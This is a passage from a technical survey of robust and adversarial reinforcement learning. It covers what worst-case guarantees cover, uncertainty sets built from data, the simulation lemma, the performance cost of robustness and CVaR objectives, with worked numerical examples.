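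Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained best responses by combining search and reinforcement learning. Their estimates converged to the exact exploitability in small games where they could calculate it. They developed the method for large games, where an exact best response cannot feasibly be computed and the estimates cannot be checked this way. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) points out that most learned attackers explore by adding simple random variation to their actions, so they need a lot of experience to find a good attack.

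The effort put into searching for attacks therefore matters as much as the result. In their 2021 study of false observations, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries against each agent. Andam and colleagues tested six defences against 432 versions of one learned attack, which differed only in their training settings, and found that settings that worked well against one defence often failed against another. A tester who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses it on the others will make those others look more robust than they are. Andam and colleagues add that earlier work used as few as 30 adversaries and often did not report the range of settings. They suggest using the CVaR over all attackers when the single worst result is too strict a standard.

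A test should also cover several protagonists, because the outcome of adversarial training varies between runs. In *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), adversaries altered an agent's actions to steer it toward their own goals. After adversarial training, new adversaries learned little against agents from some random seeds, but agents from other seeds were as vulnerable as before.

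In tests by Wu, Zhang and colleagues on the walker task, the average worst-case return was at most about 258 for RARL and 342 for UACER. These are only upper bounds, so they don't establish which method has the better worst case. A stronger adversary could still push UACER's return below RARL's.

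## What does a worst-case guarantee cover?

Suppose that a computer finds a policy's worst-case return $z=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)$ exactly. Then

$$R(\pi,P)\ \ge\ z\qquad\text{for every model }P\in\mathcal{P}.$$

The worst-case guarantee is only that a policy's expected return is at least $z$, its minimum over the uncertainty set, for every model in that set. This follows from the definition of a minimum. The guarantee holds for any policy, and the maximin policy has the highest $z$. For the robot that always walks, $z$ is 7.87, so its expected return is at least 7.87 whenever its chance of falling is between 0.01 and 0.03.

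The guarantee covers the average over many runs. If the chance of falling is 0.03 at each step, the robot falls within its first 14 steps in about 35 percent of runs and earns less than 7.87. A designer who wants to limit how bad a single run can be needs a different objective.

### What the bound leaves open

Most obviously, the guarantee doesn't cover a model outside the set. If a worn joint raises the walking robot's chance of falling to 0.05, its expected return drops to 6.90, and at 0.10 it drops to 5.26. The designer would not see either drop in the calculation that produced 7.87.

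The model may also leave something out. If the reward counts only steps taken, a robot that damages the furniture can still meet its guarantee. Leaving something out of the state can be less serious. Suppose the robot's motors affect its balance as they heat up, but the state records only whether it is upright. Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, the bound of 7.87 still holds as long as the chance of falling at each step, given everything that has happened so far, stays between 0.01 and 0.03.

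If the set is not rectangular, the guarantee can fail when nature varies its choice over time. In an example from Grand-Clément, an agent with no choices to make moves between two states and earns 1 whenever it stays where it is. At each step it goes to the first state with probability $\lambda$ and to the second with probability $1-\lambda$, regardless of its current state. Nature may choose any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If nature must keep $\lambda$ fixed and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent's return is at least 4.99 out of a possible 10. But if nature can alternate between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, the agent changes state at every step and earns nothing. A designer who expects such changes can get the correct guarantee of 0 by computing the worst case over a larger, rectangular set that allows a separate $\lambda$ for each state.

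Finally, the guarantee assumes an exact solution. In a small problem with a rectangular set, a designer can check a claimed bound without trusting the program that produced it. Take any list of values $v$ that satisfies

$$v(s)\ \le\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_s}\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

in every state. By the same argument as for the robust Bellman equation, $v$ is then a valid lower bound wherever it came from. For the walking robot, 7.8 passes the test because $1+0.873\times7.8=7.81$, and 7.9 fails because the right-hand side is 7.897. Checking the inequality for a critic network across a continuous state space is far harder, and training does not attempt it. Testing a trained policy with fresh adversaries doesn't fill this gap, because such tests bound the worst-case return from above and a guarantee must bound it from below.

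### Changes that an action adversary cannot imitate

A guarantee against one kind of interference may also fail to cover the faults that worry the designer. Many methods let the adversary alter only the protagonist's actions, although the designer is mainly worried about a wrong mass or friction coefficient. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that such an adversary can represent only a restricted class of systems, and that this class probably excludes the altered masses and friction coefficients they tested.

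The adversary's strength is one limit on the guarantee. In the experiments, the protagonist's motor commands ranged from −1 to 1, and the adversary could add up to 0.25 in either direction. Suppose a motor drives a single mass along a frictionless track. If the real mass is $k$ times the simulated one, a full command of 1 produces the same acceleration as a command of $1/k$ in the simulator. To imitate this, the adversary must subtract $1-1/k$ from the command. With at most 0.25 available, it can imitate masses between 0.8 and 1.33 times the nominal one at full command. The tests on HalfCheetah and Ant multiplied the torso's mass by factors from 0.5 to 1.5.

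A stronger adversary would still be limited by where the motors act. Take a pole hinged to a cart, with a motor that pushes only the cart. Let $\theta$ be the pole's angle from upright, $\ell$ its length, $m$ a mass at its tip, $x$ the cart's position and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If friction in the hinge resists the pole's rotation with strength $b$, the pole obeys

$$\ell\,\ddot\theta=g\sin\theta-\ddot x\cos\theta-\frac{b}{m\ell}\,\dot\theta .$$

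Suppose the simulator has $b=0$ and the real hinge is stiff. An adversary that changes the motor force can't reproduce the real motion of both the cart and the pole, because it has one force with which to match two accelerations. If it changes the cart's acceleration $\ddot x$ so that the pole turns as if the hinge were stiff, the cart moves wrongly. Friction under a robot's feet causes a similar problem. An adversary that alters motor commands can weaken a step, but it can't make a foot slide under a push that the simulated floor would hold.

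Control engineers call a disturbance matched if it enters through the same channel as the control input. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025), which concerns heavy machinery, explains that a controller can compensate directly for matched disturbances, but unmatched ones are harder. An action adversary produces only matched disturbances, so it prepares the protagonist for the easier kind. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, also notes that action perturbations limit the variety of changes to the dynamics.

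The adversary in RARL avoids part of this problem by pushing on the body directly. *Continuous-Time Fitted Value Iteration for Robust Policies* (2021) goes further by combining four adversaries, which alter the state, the action, the observation and the model's parameters. A single adversary with enough freedom could imitate all four, but according to the paper, it would ignore the structure of the gap between simulator and reality and make the policy too conservative.

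### Just outside the set

A model slightly outside the uncertainty set cannot do unlimited harm. Suppose that for every state and action, the true transition probabilities are within total variation distance $d$ of some model in the set, and that rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Under the two models, the values of any policy differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,d\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because a misplaced unit of probability can lose the agent all its future reward, up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the other because the error can recur at every step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) stresses this dependence on the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

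With $\gamma=0.99$, $d=0.01$ and $R_{\max}=1$, the formula gives 99, and the highest possible return is 100. An error of one percentage point in each transition therefore leaves the designer with almost no guarantee. With $\gamma=0.9$, the same error lowers the return by at most 0.9 out of a possible 10. Errors in the reward matter much less. If every reward is wrong by up to 0.01, the return with $\gamma=0.99$ changes by at most 1 out of 100.

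The formula is too pessimistic for long horizons, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove. The usual proof lets the model misplace another $d$ of probability at every step. With $d=0.01$, this adds up to all the probability after 100 steps, and the count then continues past 100 percent. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two distributions over states, the part on which the models still agree. At least a share $1-d$ of the overlap survives each step, so after 100 steps at least $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, remains. When only the transitions are wrong, this gives the bound

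$$\frac{\gamma\,d\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma d)} .$$

The table compares the two bounds for $\gamma=0.99$ and $R_{\max}=1$.

| Error per transition, $d$ | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 |

No general bound can be tighter than the one in the right-hand column, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. An agent earns 1 per step in a state that it never leaves, for a return of 100. If under the true model it has a 1 percent chance at each step of moving to a state that has no reward and that it can't leave, its return is only 50.3. An error of one percentage point can therefore roughly halve the return if its effect is permanent.

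In most problems the loss is smaller. For the walking robot, with $\gamma=0.9$, a rise in the chance of falling from 0.03 to 0.05 means $d=0.02$. Lobel and Parr's bound on the loss is then 1.53, while the actual loss is 0.98. If a designer can specify the wider range, it is better to enlarge the uncertainty set and recompute the worst case than to subtract a general bound from the old guarantee.

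### Sets built from data

A designer can build the set around the transition frequencies in a dataset instead of guessing a range. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) describes the standard construction, which, for each state and action, includes every distribution $p$ within a certain L1 distance of the observed frequencies $\hat p$. The L1 distance $\|p-\hat p\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance.

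Weissman's inequality gives the radius. If $n$ samples come from a distribution $p$ over $S$ possible next states, then

$$\Pr\big(\|p-\hat p\|_1\ge\psi\big)\ \le\ 2^S e^{-n\psi^2/2}.$$

The factor $2^S$ appears because the L1 distance depends on whichever group of next states has the largest error, and there are $2^S$ such groups. The designer wants the sets for all $SA$ pairs of state and action to contain the truth at once, with a total chance of failure of at most $\delta$. By the union bound, which adds up the individual chances of failure, it is enough to allow $\delta/(SA)$ for each pair. Solving for the radius gives

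$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}} .$$

With 10 states, 4 actions, 1,000 samples per state-action pair and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is 13.6 and the radius is about 0.165. Even after 40,000 samples, nature may therefore move about 8 percent of the probability at every step. In Lobel and Parr's example with $\gamma=0.99$, a shift of this size would reduce a nominal return of 100 to a guaranteed return of about 11.

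Halving the radius takes four times as much data. More states also require more data. With 100 states and the same 4 actions, keeping the radius at 0.165 takes about 5,750 samples per pair, or 2.3 million in total. Petrik and Russell show that if the order of the states by value is known in advance, $S$ can replace $2^S$ in the formula. With 1,000 samples per pair, this shrinks the radius from 0.165 to 0.134 for 10 states, and from 0.40 to 0.16 for 100.

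Petrik and Russell also argue that the set need not contain the true model. A lower bound on one policy's return requires only that, for each state and the action the policy chooses there, the set includes a distribution at least as bad as the true one. In the earlier example, three next states were worth 10, 6 and 0. If their true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 8.2. A set containing only the distribution 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 excludes the truth, but it gives an average of 7.2, which is a safe lower bound. Their algorithm, RSVF, looks for small sets of this kind. It builds a set that is safe for one list of state values, solves the robust MDP, and enlarges the set if the solution has different values for which the set is not yet safe. The resulting guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, whereas the standard construction covers every policy.

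The meaning of "95 percent" also differs between the two methods. In the standard construction, if many designers each collected a fresh dataset, at least 95 percent of them would get a set that contains the true model. Grand-Clément notes that the computed return is therefore a valid lower bound with at least that probability. The bound may hold even when the true model lies outside the set, since that model may still give a higher return than the worst one inside. RSVF is Bayesian, so the designer starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it with the data. Its 95 percent is the probability that the bound holds given this particular dataset, and the accuracy of that probability depends on the prior.

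Both methods assume that each recorded next state came from the true transition probabilities of the system where the policy will run, whichever policy collected the data. The 95 percent confidence level accounts only for sampling error. If the samples come from a simulator, or from the same robot before its joints wore out, the set is centered on the wrong model, and more data makes this worse. Suppose the simulated robot falls in 1 percent of steps and the real one in 5 percent. A small dataset may happen to give a range wide enough to include 5 percent, but a million simulated steps will almost certainly exclude it.

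### Tests inside and outside the trained range

Experiments can show what happens outside the guarantee if the tester records which conditions the training covered. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents control simulated machines and also decide how long to wait before the next control update. When the cart-pole's mass was 30 percent below the nominal value, the interval between updates fell by 37 percent, and a safety filter intervened 13.9 percent of the time. Randomizing the mass by up to 40 percent during training removed this sensitivity. The 30 percent error lies within that training range, so the result is not evidence about larger errors.

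Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, tested on both sides of the limit. Their method, cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA), changes the adversary's goal. As in H-infinity control, it compares the harm with the effort. The controller minimizes, and the adversary maximizes,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|w_t\|^2\big]},$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $w_t$ is the adversary's force. Doubling the force quadruples the denominator, so it helps the adversary only if the cost more than quadruples. Taken literally, the ratio grows without limit as the force shrinks to zero, because some cost remains even without a disturbance. Lee and Lee's implementation avoids this by adding 1 to each of the two averages that scale the updates. They state that the method has no formal H-infinity guarantee. The ratio describes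 the controller's performance against the adversary it trained with, and an H-infinity bound would have to hold for every disturbance.

Lee and Lee's harder task is to balance a two-link pole on a cart. In training, the adversary pushed the upper link with a force of at most 5. In the test, they removed the adversary and applied a constant force. The table gives the average cost (lower is better) over 20 training runs and how often the pole fell under the CoDRA controller.

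| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method | Falls with CoDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 | 0% |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 | 8% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 | 78% |

CoDRA had the lowest cost throughout, including at a force of 6, which was outside the trained range. But its fall rate rose from 8 percent at a force of 4 to 78 percent at 6, where it lost most of its advantage. Lee and Lee did not test a force of 5, so the decline may have begun inside the trained range. They also note that a constant force is not a worst-case test, so even the results at 2 and 4 are only examples of what the controller can withstand. An adversary that timed its pushes might do more harm with less force.

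Lee and Lee also changed the masses of the two links by factors of 0.5 and 2. Their adversary had only applied forces, so the controller had not been trained on changes in mass. CoDRA had the lowest cost for eight of the nine combinations of masses. In the ninth, where the lower link was light and the upper one heavy, its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic action adversary. Across all nine combinations, CoDRA's average advantage over a controller trained with random pushes was too small to rule out chance.

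On an easier task, a single pole with no penalty for falling, the adversary's limit was 2.5 and the largest test force was again 6. CoDRA's cost was 34.1, compared with 28.5 for RARL and 28.8 for a controller trained with no disturbance, although the runs varied too much to establish a ranking. Lee and Lee suggest that CoDRA helps most where an unrestrained adversary would destabilize training.

### How much weight transfer can bear

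Defenders of adversarial training can reply that robustness often extends beyond the set. RARL's robots coped with altered torso masses, and Vinitsky and colleagues' adversary populations helped Hopper on unfamiliar friction settings. One plausible reason is that a controller that keeps a pole nearer to upright has more room to recover from any disturbance. Another is that small changes in physics often have small effects.

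These are good reasons to try the method, but they are not a guarantee. The same populations helped Ant much less, and CoDRA's success on the double pole did not carry over to the single one. No theory in these studies would have let a designer predict these differences. Transfer is also weak evidence that training found the maximin policy. On Hopper, protagonists trained against a single adversary also did better on the unfamiliar friction settings, but they did badly against other adversaries from inside the intended set.

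A successful test outside the range is evidence about the conditions tested and, if the physics changes smoothly, about nearby conditions. When a particular condition matters, the designer can include it in the uncertainty set instead of relying on transfer, but this may change which policy is best. If the designer extends the walking robot's range of fall probabilities to 0.05, the worst-case return for walking drops to 6.90. Running still guarantees 7.14, so running becomes the maximin policy.

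## How much ordinary performance does worst-case training give up?

The robustness cost of a policy is the return it gives up under ordinary conditions, compared with a policy optimized for those conditions. Let $D$ stand for the ordinary conditions, which may be the nominal model alone or a realistic distribution over models. For a robust policy $\pi_{\text{rob}}$, the cost is

$$C=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\big[R(\pi,P)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{P\sim D}\big[R(\pi_{\text{rob}},P)\big].$$

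On the three floors, Fast has the best average return, 83, and the maximin policy, Crawl, averages 28.75. Crawl therefore gives up 54.25 in average return. If the designer counts only the dry floor as ordinary, Crawl gives up 70. This loss can never be negative, because no policy does better under $D$ than the best one.

### When extreme caution pays

Suppose the floor can only be dry or icy, and let $q$ be the probability of ice. The average returns are then $100-100q$ for Fast, $80-70q$ for Careful and $30-10q$ for Crawl. Fast has the best average when $q$ is below 2/3, Careful when $q$ is between 2/3 and 5/6, and Crawl only when $q$ is above 5/6.

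The same calculation works for any two policies and two conditions. If the more cautious policy loses $L$ in the good condition and gains $G$ in the bad one, it has the better average when

$$q>\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

Crawl scores 50 less than Careful on a dry floor and 10 more on ice, so it has the better average only if ice gets a weight of more than 50/60. For the robot that chose between running and walking, walking scored 4.62 less than running under the nominal model and 0.73 more in the worst case. Walking therefore has the better average only if the designer gives the worst-case fall probabilities a weight of more than 0.86.

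The maximin rule chooses Crawl whatever $q$ is. This caution is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is very large. Suppose both Fast and Careful would wreck the robot on ice, for a return of −2,000. Crawl then has the best average return once the probability of ice exceeds about 3 percent, so a designer who expects ice one time in twenty would choose it without any worst-case objective. A worst-case objective is more useful when $q$ is unknown or an opponent controls it.

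### Caution that comes from the uncertainty set

Much of the performance given up on the three floors comes from including ice in the set. Without ice, Careful becomes the maximin policy, and the amount given up under the original forecast falls from 54.25 to 9.5.

Rectangularity can add further caution, because it lets nature make every state as bad as possible at once. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, wanted to limit this. They give the example of a patient whose chances of getting better or worse depend on the same genetic and demographic factors in every state of health. Their r-rectangular sets build all transition probabilities from $r$ shared distributions over next states, called factors:

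$$P_{sa}=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}^{i}\,w_i .$$

The weights $u_{sa}^i$ are known, non-negative and sum to one for each state and action. Nature chooses each factor $w_i$ from its own set. Suppose one factor describes recovery and another relapse, and a low dose gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If nature makes the relapse factor worse, the change applies to every state and dose that uses that factor. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that some deterministic policy is optimal for such a set, as long as the reward does not depend on the next state, and that a version of robust value iteration finds it.

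They compared these sets with s-rectangular ones on two small problems: deciding when to repair a machine that wears out, and choosing among three drug doses for a patient. They scaled returns so that the nominal policy earns 100 under the nominal model. In the table below, each probability may differ from its nominal value by at most 0.09. The last column gives the average over 10,000 random models within that limit, and a dash marks a figure they did not report.

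| Problem | Policy | Nominal return | Worst case, factor set | Worst case, s-rectangular set | Random models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Nominal | 100 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 97.6 |
| Repair | Robust, factor set | 100 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 97.6 |
| Repair | Robust, s-rectangular set | 97.8 | – | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| Dosage | Nominal | 100 | 35.6 | 31.5 | – |
| Dosage | Robust, factor set | 92.9 | 36.6 | – | 73.8 |
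| Dosage | Robust, s-rectangular set | 89.6 | – | 38.7 | 64.9 |

In the repair problem, the robust policy for the factor set was the nominal policy, so it gave up no nominal return. The s-rectangular policy gave up 2.2 under the nominal model to gain 1.2 in the worst case. In the dosage problem, the factor policy gave up 7.1 of nominal return to gain only 0.9 in the worst case, while the s-rectangular policy gave up 10.4 to gain 7.2. By the break-even rule, a designer would need to put a weight of 0.88 on the worst case to prefer the factor policy to the nominal one, and 0.59 to prefer the s-rectangular policy. The worst-case returns of 36.6 and 38.7 are not directly comparable, because each is a minimum over a different set of models.

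On random models, the factor policy did better than the s-rectangular one in both problems. This may only show that less conservative policies do better when the model is not chosen adversarially. When the limit on each probability was 0.05, the factor policy for the dosage problem had the same nominal and worst-case returns as the nominal policy, so it was probably the same policy. It averaged 82.1 on random models, compared with 74.5 for the s-rectangular policy.

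Goyal and Grand-Clément attribute the milder worst cases to the links between states. However, the reward in both problems does not depend on the next state, and Grand-Clément's later notes confirm that some rectangular set then gives each stationary policy the same worst-case return as the linked set. For any list of state values, the worst choice of $w_i$ is the one with the lowest average value, and it is the worst for every state and action that uses the factor. Nature therefore never has to give the agent a better outcome in one state to give it a worse one in another.

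The difference more likely comes from the size of the sets. The s-rectangular set has one budget of changes for all the actions in a state. If a policy always takes the same action there, nature can use the whole budget on that action. The total change can then be $\sqrt2$ times as large as in the factor set in the repair problem, which has two actions, and $\sqrt3$ times as large in the dosage problem, which has three.

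A link between states reduces caution only when the same change hurts in one state and helps in another, as in the earlier example with states A and B. With factor sets, this conflict can arise only if rewards depend on the next state. Grand-Clément shows that computing a fixed policy's worst-case return is then NP-hard, even with a single factor.

### The best controller for noise is not the best for pushes

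Some cost remains even if the uncertainty set is right and the solution is exact. Suppose a controller has to keep a number $x$ near zero while random noise $w$ with a variance of 1 disturbs it at every step. The controller corrects a share $k$ of the current deviation:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,\qquad u_t=-kx_t,\qquad \text{cost}_t=x_t^2+u_t^2 .$$

With noise alone, the average cost per step is $(1+k^2)/(2k-k^2)$. If an adversary replaces the noise with a steady push $d$, the state settles at $d/k$ and the cost per step is $(1+1/k^2)\,d^2$. For any $k$ up to 1, no other disturbance with the same average squared size causes a higher long-run average cost.

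| Share corrected, $k$ | Average cost with noise | Cost with a steady push of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 0.68 | 1.629 | 3.16 |
| 0.76 | 1.674 | 2.73 |
| 1.00 | 2.000 | 2.00 |

The best controller for noise corrects about 62 percent of the deviation ($k = 0.62$), which saves effort because later noise may cancel the rest. A steady push never cancels, so the best controller for it corrects the whole deviation ($k = 1$). Raising $k$ slightly above 0.62 gives up little ordinary performance here, because the ordinary cost hardly changes near its minimum. Raising it to 0.68 increases the ordinary cost by 0.7 percent and reduces the cost of a push by 13 percent. Raising it to 1 increases the ordinary cost by 24 percent and reduces the cost of a push by 45 percent.

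Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove general bounds for linear systems. Their controller faces random noise and an adversary at the same time. The adversary pays a penalty of $\gamma^2$ for each unit of squared force ($\gamma$ is not the discount factor here), so a lower $\gamma$ means a stronger adversary and a more robust controller. When $\gamma$ is large enough, the increase in cost under noise alone lies, up to constants that depend on the system, between

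$$\frac{\sigma^2\eta^2}{\gamma^4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu\,\gamma^4},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The number $\nu$ measures how well the controller can move the system in the direction that is hardest to control. The number $\eta$ measures how strongly disturbances can move the system under the ordinary controller. Both bounds fall about sixteenfold when $\gamma$ doubles. The lower bound shows that some cost is unavoidable, and that it is larger for systems that disturbances can easily move. The upper bound allows a larger cost for systems that are hard to steer.

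Lee and colleagues varied how strongly velocity influences position in a system where the controller can directly change only the velocity. When the influence was weak, the robust controller performed much worse than the ordinary one under noise alone. The gap narrowed steadily as the influence grew. An engineer may therefore be able to reduce the performance lost to robustness by adding a better motor, without changing the training objective.

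### Training that settles on a low return

In deep reinforcement learning, the search for a policy can cause an additional loss of ordinary performance. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive false observations. Its theory assumes that a false observation never changes which action is best. The policy that is optimal without an attack then takes the same actions under attack, so it is also the most robust policy, and an exact solution would give up no ordinary performance for robustness.

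Training against the strongest adversary lowered the return without an attack by 32 to 72 percent on four simulated robots. The table compares ordinary PPO with this kind of training and with BAR-PPO, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. Each cell gives the average return without an attack, then the lowest average return under six kinds of attack. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents with each method and reported the median.

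| Robot | PPO | Strongest adversary | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to the way policy-gradient methods search. These methods change a policy in small steps and stop when no small step raises its score. The strongest adversary barely lowers the score of a robust policy but sharply lowers the score of a vulnerable one. If the path from a poor robust policy to a good one passes through vulnerable policies, the score now drops along the way, and training stops at the poor policy. In a small example with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor policy for this reason.

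To remedy this, BAR-PPO weakens the adversary, which now looks for the false reading that most changes the agent's action probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, rather than the one that most lowers the return. Such a change may do little harm to the return, so the valleys are shallower. BAR-PPO also mixes in the ordinary training objective. Even without that mixture, training against the weaker adversary instead of the strongest one raised the undisturbed return by 75 to 156 percent and the lowest return under attack by 4 to 209 percent.

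Because both returns rose, much of the original loss was not necessary for robustness. The agents trained against the strongest adversary had stopped at policies that were worse on both measures. BAR-PPO's ordinary return is still 4 percent below PPO's on HalfCheetah and 7 percent below on Ant. Part of this gap may be unavoidable, since the experiments limited the error in each measurement but did not ensure that the best action stayed the same. The six attacks give only an upper bound on the worst-case return. The results concern false observations, so the same remedy may not work for wrong masses or friction coefficients.

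### Rare events and the need for data

A worst-case objective can also change how much data the designer needs. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, but an accident would permanently end its rewards. The designer does not know whether the nominal probability of an accident is zero or 1 in 10,000 per step. The table shows how much this difference matters for an ordinary calculation and for worst-case calculations over two uncertainty sets. The first set is a total variation ball of radius 0.01, and the second is a chi-square ball of radius 1, where the distance from the nominal distribution $\hat p$ is $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2/\hat p(s')$.

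| Calculation | Return if the probability is 0 | Return if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 99.0 |
| Worst case, total variation | 50.3 | 50.0 |
| Worst case, chi-square | 100 | 50.0 |

With total variation, nature may add an accident probability of 0.01 whether or not accidents occur in the data, so the exact nominal probability hardly matters and the designer needs less data than for the ordinary calculation. The chi-square ball instead divides each squared change by the nominal probability. Nature cannot use a transition whose nominal probability is zero, but it can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.0101. The worst-case return therefore depends on whether accidents are impossible or merely very rare. The designer would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one accident that rare.

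### Defences that do more harm than the attack

Designers sometimes try to avoid retraining by filtering an existing agent's observations. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) show that this can also reduce performance. They tested 192 combinations of agents, attacks and filters on a lunar-landing task and a highway-driving task. Each score is the agent's return across several attack strengths, divided by its return with neither an attack nor a filter, so a score of 1 means no loss.

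On the landing task, a simple attack reduced the score of a DQN agent, which learns the value of each action, to 0.79. Averaging the last three observations raised the score slightly, to 0.81. A filter that clipped unusual measurements lowered it to −0.45, and a detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered it to −2.02. Averaging helped most against a stronger attack on a SAC agent, raising the score from 0.59 to 0.75.

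On the highway task, the attacks did no measurable harm to the SAC agent, which scored about 1.00 without a filter. The detector reduced the score to between 0.15 and 0.17, and averaging reduced it to about 0.54, so the filters must have caused these losses. Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong, but their highway results contradict this. None of these filters involves worst-case training, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much ordinary performance an agent loses by training against an adversary. It does show why testers should also run every defence without an attack.

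### When robust training raises the ordinary return

Adversarial training sometimes improves performance even when nothing disturbs the agent. RARL's best policies scored 7 to 8 percent higher than TRPO's on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. In Li and colleagues' comparison, PPO with a smoothness penalty scored 3518 on Hopper and 4875 on Walker2d, while ordinary PPO scored 3081 and 4662. BAR-PPO also beat ordinary PPO on both robots.

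As with RARL, these gains mean that ordinary training had stopped short of the best policy, and the adversary may have helped the search. The adversary may also teach the agent to keep a safer margin. On Hopper, the standard deviation of return across episodes was 638 for ordinary PPO and 20 for BAR-PPO, which suggests that the ordinary agent sometimes fell over even without an attack. Uneven tuning may also explain the gains, since Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty for each robust method, whereas ordinary PPO has no such setting. Mohan and colleagues had a related problem on the landing task, where a PPO agent scored well above 1 under attack. They attribute the score to a poorly trained agent that happened to benefit from noise, and warn against reading it as robustness.

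Comparing against a weak baseline understates how much ordinary performance worst-case training gives up. An ordinary policy with the same amount of training and tuning is a fairer baseline, though it may still not be optimal.

A robust controller can also perform better in ordinary conditions if those conditions differ from the nominal model. Lee and colleagues simulated the flight control of a Boeing 747. When the noise averaged zero, as the nominal model assumed, the ordinary controller did best and the robust one came close. When the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, the robust controller did better, although no adversary was acting. If the real aircraft meets drifting winds, the performance loss measured under the nominal model overstates the actual loss.

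## Are there objectives between the average and the worst case?

Several objectives let a designer get more protection than the average gives without preparing for the worst model in the set. Most of them keep the adversary but either limit how far it can depart from the designer's forecast or penalize it for departing.

### The average over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, has a game form. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ and return $z_i$, then

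$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_q\Big\{\sum_i q_iz_i:\ 0\le q_i\le\frac{p_i}{\alpha},\ \sum_iq_i=1\Big\}.$$

The adversary picks new probabilities $q$, but it cannot make any outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. It does best by raising the probability of the worst outcome to that limit, then the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This puts all the weight on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases.

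In the example with three floors, a level of 0.2 lets the adversary raise the probability of ice from 0.05 to 0.25 and the probability of a wet floor from 0.15 to 0.75.

| Level $\alpha$ | Fast | Careful | Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 73.5 | 28.75 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 47.5 | 23.75 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

CVaR equals the average at level 1 and already equals the worst case at level 0.05, because ice has a probability of 0.05. Careful is best for every level between about 0.064 and 0.525, so the designer does not need to set $\alpha$ precisely. Unlike the maximin rule, CVaR also depends on how rare a condition is. If ice had a probability of one in a million, the adversary could raise it to only 20 in a million at level 0.05.

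The designer must choose the tail fraction and the original probabilities. The resulting score is a lower bound on the average under any forecast within the limits. For example, Careful averages at least 47.5 as long as the true probability of ice is at most 0.25 and that of a wet floor is at most 0.75.

CVaR ignores everything above the tail. Two policies with the same worst fifth of outcomes get the same score when that fifth is the tail, even if one does much better otherwise. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) therefore optimizes the average among the policies with the best CVaR. In its experiments, this improved the average in every task without lowering the CVaR.

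### CVaR over a whole run

Returns vary by chance even when the model is known exactly. For the robot that can run or walk, the worst fifth of returns under the nominal model averages 4.69 if it always runs and 6.19 if it always walks. CVaR at 0.2 is this average, so walking is better by that measure, although running has the higher average over all returns.

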